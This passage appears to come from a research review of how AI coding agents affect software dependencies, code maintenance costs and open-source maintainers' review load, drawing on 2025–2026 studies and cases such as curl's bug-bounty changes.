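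Agents are less reliable at choosing versions. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, wrote 60 tasks that each asked for a feature without naming a package, and gave each task to two agents three times. In runs where the agent declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an out-of-date version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%.

Much of this came from GitHub Actions, a service that automates builds and tests, where both agents chose an old version every time. Without those runs, the rates are 10% and 22%. Most package managers have an install command that looks up the newest release, and agents that used it generally got that release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote a version from memory, for example version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. These components are build tools, which exposure counts tend to miss.

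The newest version of a package contains the latest fixes, but it is also where a malicious update first appears, so some teams deliberately wait a few days before updating. Sharma and colleagues treat the newest version as the safe one, but a rule that agents must always take it protects against attacks on known flaws in older versions while increasing exposure to hijacked releases.

### Whether assistants check before installing

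An agent could avoid some bad packages by checking where they came from. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. Shan took six real research programs and made nine copies of each. Most carried evidence of origin, such as an SBOM, a signed release or a build attestation. Two of the nine had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, and one was left unmodified as the control. Shan then asked three models to install the copies, in 1,920 trials overall, and logged the files they opened and the commands they ran.

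In 9 of the 1,920 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened some of this evidence before deciding whether to install. It never ran a command to verify any of it, so it could not tell a valid signature from one by the wrong issuer. In a smaller supplement with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K2.6, the assistant opened evidence in one of 194 trials. Requiring approval before each command made no difference, but a script granted every request, so the experiment did not test what a careful human would have done.

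The overall rate of 0.5% is low partly because 1,200 of the trials used a small model running on a personal computer. For the two larger models in the main study, the rate was 9 in 720, or 1.3%. A more serious limitation is that the assistants installed from a local copy of the source code, without network access, so they had less reason to look for a signature than an agent that downloads a package by name. Shan also had no human comparison group, and plenty of developers probably skip these checks too. Even so, with a rate this low, a project can't count on an agent noticing its attestations unless something makes the agent look.

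Shan concludes that the program running the model should do the checking. Sharma and colleagues built a tool called YUL that does this for package versions. When an agent tries to declare a dependency, YUL looks up the package in the registry and blocks the attempt if the version is old or the package doesn't exist. With YUL installed, Opus ended on the newest version in 93% of the runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek in 96%. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack because YUL recommended releases newer than the model's training data, including one with a version number it described as one that "doesn't sound real".

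### Writing the function instead

An agent can also write the code itself instead of installing a package. Sharma and colleagues built their npm tasks around the registry's ten most-downloaded packages, yet Opus 5.5 declared no dependencies in 21 of the 30 npm runs without YUL. Nobody has yet measured how far developers can steer this choice, but *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a plan for a controlled experiment.

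The best evidence that replacing packages with local code can work comes from Singla and Davis (2026), in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*. They chose nine JavaScript packages and, for each, 20 repositories that used it. In each repository, an agent removed the package and wrote local code for only the functions the repository needed. Afterwards, 64,477 of the 64,634 existing checks still passed, and nothing broke in 166 of the 180 cases. The replacements exposed 93% fewer functions and other entry points than the original packages. Results were weakest for lodash, a large collection of general-purpose functions, where 4 of the 20 replacements failed at least one check.

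Singla and Davis used only repositories that built cleanly and already had working checks, which probably favored the agent. Code can also pass those checks without behaving like the original, just as the faulty Wardclock fix passed its test.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites research in which over 70% of the code in the average Python project's dependency network never ran, so there is a lot to remove. Removing a package also ends the user's exposure to its maintainers and its own dependencies.

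In the example graph, suppose the message reader's developers ask an agent for forty lines of code to replace Wardclock. The scheduler's exposure falls from four packages to two, because the time-zone database came in only through Wardclock. But the new code still depends on the dates when clocks change. Governments alter those dates, and the developers will no longer receive the database's updates. If the new code repeats Wardclock's mistake about 1:30, a later fix to the package won't correct it. The code won't appear in a list of components, and a warning about Wardclock will seem not to apply.

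When a thousand projects share a package, one user's report can lead to a fix for all of them, but if each has a private copy, each has to discover its own mistake. These mistakes may not be independent. If five models can invent the same 104 package names, models could well make the same error about 1:30 in many separate projects. Nobody has shown that this happens, but such a flaw could spread as widely as one in a popular package, with no arrows in the graph to trace it.

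Shared code doesn't always have many reviewers. Wardclock has only Tomas, so a project that replaces it loses less scrutiny than one that replaces a large package with many reviewers. Singla and Davis recommend replacing a package with generated code mainly where the function is narrow, stable and well tested. A routine that formats text would often qualify. Encryption would be a poor candidate, because much of its safety comes from outsiders who keep looking for flaws and from fixes that reach everyone. For the cases in between, a project could record which package and version each piece of generated code replaced, so that a fix to the original prompts someone to check the copy. Singla and Davis list provenance and updating among the problems researchers still have to solve.

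## Does AI-written code cost more to maintain?

AI-written code probably needs more bug fixes than human code, but nobody has shown that it costs more to maintain overall. Developers don't seem to change it more often in total, and some studies find that it lasts longer. The clearest extra work comes from volume, because projects that adopt AI tools end up with more code to maintain.

A direct test would have a person and an AI each write the same feature, then add up the hours people later spend changing, fixing and updating each version. For Wardclock, the total would include Tomas's work on the 1:30 mistake but not the time Ines saved by using an agent. Writing speed and models' benchmark scores only cover the code as first written, so a change can do well on both and still take many hours to maintain.

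The total cost of maintaining code is the number of lines multiplied by the cost of maintaining each line. Suppose a person would write a feature in 1,000 lines and an agent writes it in 1,500. If each of the agent's lines also costs 20% more to maintain, the feature costs 80% more to maintain (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8), and most of the increase comes from length. Studies that compare code line by line don't measure the increase from length.

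### When people extend AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test, a randomized experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The other 75 were then each randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI.

Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment could have missed a moderate slowdown. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either, as measured by a metric from CodeScene,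 the lead author's employer.

The first group was also not fully randomized. Borg and colleagues gave the AI condition to people who said they preferred working with AI, and those people may have written different code even without it. More importantly, the experiment took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used code completion and chat, and none handed the whole task to an agent. The experiment is good evidence about that generation of tools, but a poor guide to code that an agent writes with little supervision.

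### When agents extend agent-written code

Newer experiments replace the second group of people with agents, which makes them much cheaper to run. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the bodies of selected functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-on task once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code.

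Researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Agents usually did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average gap was 8.2 points for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, and 4.1 points for bug fixes. In four of the sixteen pairings of model and benchmark, agents did equally well or better on agent-written code. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

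Standard complexity measures mostly did not predict which tasks would fail on agent code but succeed on human code. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted this better.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well coding agents build on their own code and on developers' code. The study uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes on top of the developers' earlier code, and separately on top of its own. Hidden tests checked the results. Across five coding tools and two models, one of them DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier changes also had to pass.

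Most of this maintenance burden came from faults already in the inherited code. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code was failing earlier tests before the next task began, and agents passed every test in only 1.9% of the tasks built on such code. When the inherited code passed all its tests and the next task was still unsolved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

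The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to about code that passes its tests. A rewritten function can pass its tests and still mishandle some inputs, as the Wardclock fix did, and the next agent would inherit the mistake. Pan and colleagues tested each change more thoroughly than many projects do, so they probably classed as faulty some code that an ordinary project would consider fine.

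They also assume that the project accepts whatever the agent produces. A maintainer who catches the failing changes avoids some later maintenance work but spends time earlier, on review.

### What happened to projects that adopted AI tools

Experiments can't show what happens to a project over many months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. This removes the effect of trends common to both groups, although adopters may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

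In the first month, the adopters added several times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for possible problems without running it, rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Code duplication did not change significantly.

Both increases are totals for a whole project, so a project that grows looks worse even if each line is as good as before. When He and colleagues held the size of the codebase constant, the effect on warnings vanished, and the effect on complexity shrank to 9%. Most of the added burden therefore came from having more code.

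*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design to study projects receiving their first pull requests from agents. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, and both increases lasted even where the gain in speed faded. The projects came from AIDev, whose pull requests end in mid-2025, so both studies describe early agents. Newer agents may write simpler code, but they can also write much more of it.

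### Following lines of code after they are merged

A third approach is to track what happens to individual lines of code over time. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) examined 12,996 later commits to AI-assisted code and found that many refactored, extended or fixed it. Human-written code is also changed in these ways, so without a comparison between the two, the finding can't show that AI-written code costs more to maintain.

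In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) compared agent-written and human-written code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For every added line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or removed it, and why. They report hazard ratios, which divide the rate of change for agent lines by the rate for human lines in the same project. The overall ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so agent code may have changed anywhere from 15% less often to 45% more often than human code.

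For bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. In absolute terms, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days, a difference of 13 lines per thousand.

The overall ratio varied widely between projects. It tended to be about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. But that share and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation, so lax review accounts for a small part of it at most.

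In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much such results depend on method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects, all from AIDev, until the end of 2025. They analyzed the lines in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether each line or each pull request counted equally and whether they compared code across projects or only within them.

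Code from closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method changed the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, had estimated a hazard ratio of 0.83 for all agents. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did when the researchers accounted for a single commit changing many lines in the same project.

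Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and also found no overall difference, but their result for corrections depended on how they identified them. Keyword sorting agreed poorly with human judgment, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, a method that scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits that one of them labeled.

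Other evidence on corrections is mixed. A study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, checked whether each follow-up was a fix and found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing one within 30 days. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people. The agents' files had slightly fewer later commits, 1,543 against 1,695. The most common reason for changing the agents' files was to add features, while for human files it was to fix bugs.

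AI-written code probably has a higher rate of bug fixes, since the two studies that found this used different definitions of a fix, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. None of these studies can show how much the difference adds to maintenance costs, because a line that nobody touches may be correct, unused or too confusing to risk changing, and a one-character fix can take a week to find.

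### Duplication and security flaws

Another way to compare AI and human code is to run static analysis on the code as it stands. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 19,816 files with comments crediting an AI tool. They compared these with 36,467 human-written files from the same projects and languages, of similar length where possible.

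| Measure | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| All alerts per 1,000 lines | 12.81 | 11.58 |
| Critical security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| High-severity security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Medium-severity security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.282 | 0.182 |

The lower duplication conflicts with a common complaint about AI code. People often copy code from one file to another, while an AI tends to write each piece from scratch. However, measuring duplication within projects would miss generated copies of the same package in different projects.

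High-severity security alerts were twice as common in the AI files, but critical alerts, which were rarer overall, were slightly less common there. Much of the AI code came from ChatGPT, and the sample extends only to 2025, so the doubling may not hold for current models. Xia and Miller found a smaller difference in newer code with a different scanner. Agents' commits introduced 1.51 times as many high-severity findings per line as human commits. They also introduced 1.15 times as many serious vulnerabilities through dependencies, per line of the files that list those dependencies.

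An alert marks a possible flaw that someone has to check, even though some turn out to be false alarms. Two tools agreed on different samples, which makes this one of the better-supported differences between AI and human code.

### The work of updating dependencies

A dependency creates work even if nobody changes the code that uses it. If a product contains 200 packages and each has six releases a year, its developers have 1,200 updates to consider. Twenty more packages would add 120. Many updates are trivial, but developers have to find out which ones fix a vulnerability and which ones break the product.

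*State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation), LF AI & Data and the software company ActiveState sponsored it. ActiveState's chief executive, Abby Kearns, describes the results in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Sixty percent said AI coding tools had increased the number of external dependencies in their code, and 16% said the opposite. While 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance from a high volume of updates, only 44% felt prepared for it, and 43% said they were already dealing with it.

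These figures reflect what practitioners believe, and nobody checked the 60% against lists of dependencies. Twist and Zhang's count of agents' pull requests in 2025 suggests a weaker effect, but they left out private company code and small new projects, so both findings could be right. ActiveState also has a commercial interest, because Kearns recommends getting packages from vetted sources, and supplying them is part of ActiveState's business.

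In the survey, the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). An agent can save time by preparing the update, but it reduces the risk only if the project's tests would reveal any breakage. Among teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams, but those with dedicated security may simply have more money and staff.

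Independent evidence on the growth of commercial code is scarce. Black Duck (2026), which sells software-security tools, examined 947 commercial codebases and found that the mean number of files had grown by 74% in a year. The company links this growth to AI, but the figure includes growth from all causes.

### When AI does the maintenance

The best argument against worrying about maintenance costs is that AI can also do the maintenance. If an agent can fix a bug for a few dollars, a project may be able to handle 50% more bugs. This help becomes more valuable as the amount of code grows.

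Agents already do some of the maintenance on agent-written code, though estimates of how much vary. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, and close to half of the bug fixes. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, agents made 69.6% of the fixes that their own pull requests needed. But Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to agent code, and Sawada and colleagues put the human share at about 83%. The studies measure changes in different units, which matters because an agent can rewrite thousands of lines in one commit. Xia and Miller's data also run to May 2026, when agents were more common than in the periods covered by the Rahman and Sawada studies.

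Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction rose by 8.6%. This is a correlation and depends on the disputed method of identifying corrections, but it is evidence that agents do not fix all the problems in their own code.

Even a small drop in an agent's success rate can matter to the people who handle the tasks it fails. In an experiment by Patel and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 71.7% of one set of bug fixes when it started from human code and 66.7% when it started from agent code. Out of a hundred tasks, that leaves people about 28 in the first case and 33 in the second, or nearly a fifth more. A better model would leave fewer tasks in both cases. The project would also need to know which tasks the agent had failed, and Tomas, unlike the researchers, has no hidden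 tests to check this with.

Routine work may suit agents better because it is often easier to check. In Singla and Davis's study, agents wrote local code that passed nearly all the existing checks. Sharma and colleagues found that agents usually corrected an outdated version once a tool pointed it out.

Neither result shows that an agent can keep a large system up to date for years. Pan and colleagues' benchmark provides little evidence on this either, because they excluded changes that only updated a dependency and refactoring with no visible effect. Only 10 of its 300 tasks mainly concerned dependencies or builds. Agents could save the most work on large upgrades and migrations, but success at fixing small bugs does not establish that.

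### Which costs are real

The evidence for two maintenance problems is strong enough for a project to plan around them. Adopting AI tools tends to leave a project with more code to maintain, and agents that build on faulty agent-written code rarely fix its faults. The evidence for a higher density of serious security alerts is nearly as strong, although nobody has shown how many of the extra alerts are real vulnerabilities.

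The evidence is mixed on whether agent-written code needs more fixes per line and whether it is harder to extend when well tested. Little evidence supports the common claim that developers soon throw AI code away.

No one has measured how many hours people spend maintaining code written by current agents. Borg and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with agents writing the first version and with tasks that include both finding an old fault and adding a feature. It would also need to last longer. Xia and Miller followed code for at most thirteen months, and their projects were open source and active. A hospital may run the same medication software for ten years, and the developers who understood it may have left by then.

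## How much extra work reaches maintainers, and how have projects responded?

Most maintainers say they receive more contributions than before generative AI, and most of those on large projects also say reviews take longer. Nobody has measured how many hours this adds. Careless submissions cause some of the extra work, but good ones take time too, and curl's maintainers got busier after the bad ones stopped. Projects have responded by banning AI, requiring disclosure, making contributors responsible for understanding their changes, or refusing outside code. There is very little evidence on which of these works.

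### Why a backlog grows

Suppose a team has 24 hours a week for review and each pull request takes half an hour, so the team can review 48 a week. If 60 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 12 a week, even if all 60 are excellent. After a year, 624 pull requests are waiting, which is 13 weeks of work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company with a mandate to double output, and estimated that AI had raised their output 1.72-fold at April 2026 levels of use. With the same increase, an open-source project that used to receive 35 pull requests a week would now receive 60. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so its reviewers got through most of the extra work, though the merge rate doesn't measure how carefully they reviewed it. Volunteers may not have the hours to do the same. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding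 to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning from authors at the ACM, a computing society, that many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep.

AI can also help the reviewers. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Arrive each week | Team can clear | Effect on backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | grows by 12 |
| AI cuts each review to 18 minutes | 60 | 80 | shrinks by up to 20 |
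| Reviews lengthen to 36 minutes | 60 | 40 | grows by 20 |
| A filter removes 15 bad submissions, at no cost in time | 45 | 48 | shrinks by up to 3 |
| The same filter needs 5 minutes of a person's time per submission | 45 | 38 | grows by 7 |

The filter stops the backlog from growing only if it takes less than 90 seconds of human time per submission. It will also reject some good work.

Submissions can wait a long time even when a team keeps up on average, because they arrive unevenly. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(c − a) weeks, where c is the number the team can clear each week and a is the number that arrive. For a team that can clear 48 a week, the average is a third of a week with 45 arrivals and a full week with 47. Removing a few submissions therefore shortens the wait substantially only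 when a team is near its limit.

Real pull requests can take much more or much less than half an hour to review. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Nesbitt's timeline of events in open source, reports that the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request in November 2025. Reviewing it properly could have used up the team's whole week. Obvious junk takes less time. If the 15 bad submissions take ten minutes each to reject, they use two and a half hours, while the other 45, at half an hour each, use twenty-two and a half. The team is still an hour short, and submissions worth reading account for 90% of the work.

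### What maintainers report

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that low-quality "AI slop" makes up about a quarter of incoming pull requests, and 31% on projects with more than 50 contributors. According to the survey's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers have seen contributions increase, as have 69% of those on large projects.

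Maintainers of large projects report more trouble, even though they have more people to share the work. Of these maintainers, 64% say that AI-assisted contributions have lengthened reviews. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post about the survey, Carter, the foundation's head of research, describes submissions that look clean at first but lack proper testing or don't fit the project's design. Burnout is these maintainers' top worry at 63%, compared with 60% for the quality of contributions. That ranking is uncertain, since the gap would be only three people even with a hundred respondents.

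The slop figure also needs some care. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, notes that it is an estimate from 111 respondents, whom the foundation recruited through its own newsletters and social media and through partners that included Red Hat, the main sponsor. Maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. News coverage has also made the figure's meaning less clear. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes the submissions as low quality or AI-generated, which would include good work done with AI, but the foundation's wording covers only low-quality work.

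Survey respondents who use AI said it cut the time they spend on review by more than 40%, yet most large-project maintainers said reviews take longer. Both can be true, because a review can take less of a reviewer's time and still finish later if it waits longer in the queue. Respondents said AI cut the time needed to write code by 52% on average, so contributors who put in the same hours could produce 2.08 times as much. A 40% saving on review multiplies a team's review capacity by only 1.67. A team that received 40 pull requests a week and could review 48 would then receive 83 and be able to review 80, so its queue would grow. However, contributors may spend the saved time on something else.

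*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged these pull requests and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. That suggests each one takes less time than a serious contribution, although the time to closure doesn't measure how long maintainers worked on it. The fall after May could mean that submissions improved, that projects kept more slop out, or that maintainers stopped flagging it.

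Adopting AI tools doesn't always bring many more submissions. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that many projects had adopted coding agents, but that usually only a small share of a project's contributors used them. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted AI and found no reliable change in the number of issues or pull requests opened. Issues took much longer to resolve after adoption, but the projects' average number of source-code commits also fell from 13.4 to 4.7 a month, so the delay may have come from developers losing interest rather than from a growing queue.

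### What happened in 11,097 repositories

Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, measured how human participation changed after projects adopted coding agents. Their data cover 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Because projects adopted agents at different times, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It groups projects by when they adopted agents, compares each group's change with the change over the same months in projects that had not adopted them, and averages the results across groups. A simpler regression would also compare later adopters with earlier ones, which can bias the result if the effect of adoption grows with time.

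The number of human contributors did not change significantly (p = 0.224), but their density, a measure of humans' share of participation, fell by 0.019. The newcomers' share fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption and remained at that lower level. Review depth rose by 5.3%, which the researchers interpret as work moving from writing code to reviewing it.

These effects are small. If 5.3% more depth meant 5.3% more time, the team in the queue example would clear between 45 and 46 pull requests a week instead of 48. That would matter to a team already at its limit, but the rise in arrivals is the larger problem in the example. The design also assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as other projects, which nobody can fully test. The assumption would fail for a project that adopted an agent in the same month that the project became popular.

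A second study, *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring about newcomers. It identified 1,888 projects that had adopted an agent and compared the 603 with a usable period before adoption to similar projects that had not adopted an agent. The number of newcomers did not fall significantly, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before.

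The two results are compatible because one concerns a share and the other a number. Suppose newcomers open 20 of a project's 100 pull requests. If regular contributors then use agents to raise the total to 123, the newcomers' share falls by 3.7 points even though none of them has left. Neither study can show what happens to newcomers when a project restricts contributions, since both covered projects that had started using agents themselves.

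### curl's two floods

The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019, and during 2025 its maintainers received more and more false reports written with AI. Some AI-assisted reports were already useful. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a Swedish news report from January 2026 in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, said he knew of more than a hundred that had led to fixes. But the false reports took so much time that the project decided to stop paying. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that payments would end on 31 January and called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

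The project also left HackerOne, its reporting service, tried GitHub, and returned to HackerOne in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI help. Of these reports, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the surge in AI reports. More of the remaining reports also identified real bugs that an attacker could not exploit.

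Better tools probably account for most of the improvement, but the end of curl's bounty, which removed the reward for sending rubbish, may have helped curl in particular. Asked what had changed, Stenberg replied on social media, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, which curl's bounty can't explain. They were answering an informal poll, though, so projects with nothing to report may have stayed silent.

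The number of reports kept rising. In his weekly letter of 18 May 2026, Stenberg described receiving 18 in 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier. By the end of that month, the project was averaging more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). On 5 June he wrote that 13 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record. In October 22 were waiting, and the project had brought the release forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

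### Why good reports are also work

If about the same share of reports are real as in 2024, and there are four to five times as many reports, then curl has four to five times as many vulnerabilities to fix and four to five times as many reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. The latter are harder to dismiss than they used to be, because somebody has to read a long, detailed, plausible report properly before deciding that it describes an ordinary bug. In the week of Stenberg's letter of 11 April, the project received seven reports and confirmed one. Some recent reports had turned out to be about unclear documentation.

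Suppose that assessing a report takes three hours, and that fixing, testing and announcing a confirmed vulnerability takes ten more. A project that receives seven reports a week and confirms one of them would spend 31 hours a week on this work. At a quarter of that rate, which was roughly curl's rate in 2024, it would spend under eight. Better reports don't reduce these hours and can increase them, because each confirmed vulnerability adds ten.

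Vulnerability fixes are also riskier to postpone than new features, because anyone with the same AI tools can find the same flaw, and Stenberg expects attackers to do so. Once curl publishes a fix, everyone who uses curl has to update, which is slow when organizations such as hospitals run packages that nobody there chose.

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's technology chief, who estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. The people who send reports are also often less helpful than they used to be. Many can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they describe, so the maintainer has to work out the answers alone.

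The extra work may eventually decline. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, replied to Stenberg's April post that AI was clearing out old bugs, some more than ten years old, and that there should be fewer reports and urgent releases afterwards. Stenberg mentions a similar suggestion, that findings will level off within a few years, as they did with earlier automated testing. But developers keep adding new bugs, and as of October there was no sign of leveling off in curl's numbers.

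Checking AI findings before they reach a maintainer also helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Rules for contributors

Many projects still have no policy on AI use. Of the 119 people who answered the Linux Foundation's question about policies, 35% said their project formally permits AI use, 10% said it bans AI contributions, 23% said it was planning a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one.

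A ban on AI-generated code is easy to state and lets a maintainer close a pull request without debating its merits. Saving reviewers' time is only one reason for a ban. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined the policies of 13 projects and found that the policies reflected ethical and legal concerns as well as practical ones. A project that worries about the legal status of generated code has reason to refuse a patch even if the code has no defects.

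Bans on AI-generated code are hard to enforce. Automatic detectors are so unreliable that they have flagged most of one project's code from 2021, and Vanderose found that maintainers' reasons for calling something slop ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". A ban therefore mainly stops people who are honest about their tools, some of whom would have sent careful work. Maintainers can also wrongly accuse someone who wrote every line by hand.

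Mandatory disclosure is a milder response. Its supporters want reviewers to know which changes need a closer look and which contributors might not be able to explain their own code. But in Vanderose's data, people disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop, with 1% disclosing after a maintainer asked. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one contributor in five never mentions using AI. Contributors seem least likely to disclose AI use in the changes where reviewers would most want to know about it. Patchy compliance was also one of the arguments for dropping the Linux kernel's labeling rule.

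LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, accepts AI-generated code if a human understands the change. The Linux kernel has similar rules on human review and responsibility. These rules move some of the checking back to the contributor, who saved time by using AI. They also remain relevant as models improve, because they don't depend on AI code being bad.

Under such a rule, Ines would have had to understand the change to Wardclock's time-zone function before submitting it. When Tomas asked about it, she pasted in the agent's answer, and he couldn't tell that it wasn't hers. A maintainer can test a contributor's understanding only by asking questions, which takes time, and a contributor can use a good agent to answer most of them. Six in ten contributors in the Linux Foundation survey say they already check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully. If that is accurate, the rule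 would change little for most contributors and mainly give maintainers grounds to turn away the rest.

### Closing the door

Some projects have decided that rules for contributors are not enough. Worldcube's *Is Open Source Still Worth It in 2026?* (2026) reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, announced on 15 January that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. The team said that too many came entirely from AI tools, showed little understanding of the project, and had authors who did not follow up. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site and so a weak source, tldraw's Steve Ruiz also attributed the decision to maintainers being able to generate a fix faster than they can review someone else's.

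Ruiz's argument would apply even if the slop disappeared. If a maintainer can get the same eleven lines from an agent in a few minutes, the useful part of an outside contribution is the description of the problem, which outsiders can still send. The argument is weaker for changes that need special equipment or knowledge. Tomas, for example, has never seen a hospital's messages, and an agent working for him wouldn't have either.

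Ghostty, a terminal program, now accepts contributions by invitation only and requires a discussion before any code. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which a trusted maintainer must vouch for people before they can take part. GitHub points out that open source has used such schemes before. It now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators, turn them off, or temporarily limit what certain users can do. It is also considering letting projects require a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request, and letting them automatically sort contributions against their own guidelines.

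Geerling observes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that this is a large change for a site that grew popular through pull requests. Geerling manages over 300 projects and has seen more slop in them too. Access controls on pull requests would not have helped curl much, because it was flooded with security reports, and a project that refuses those may miss a real vulnerability.

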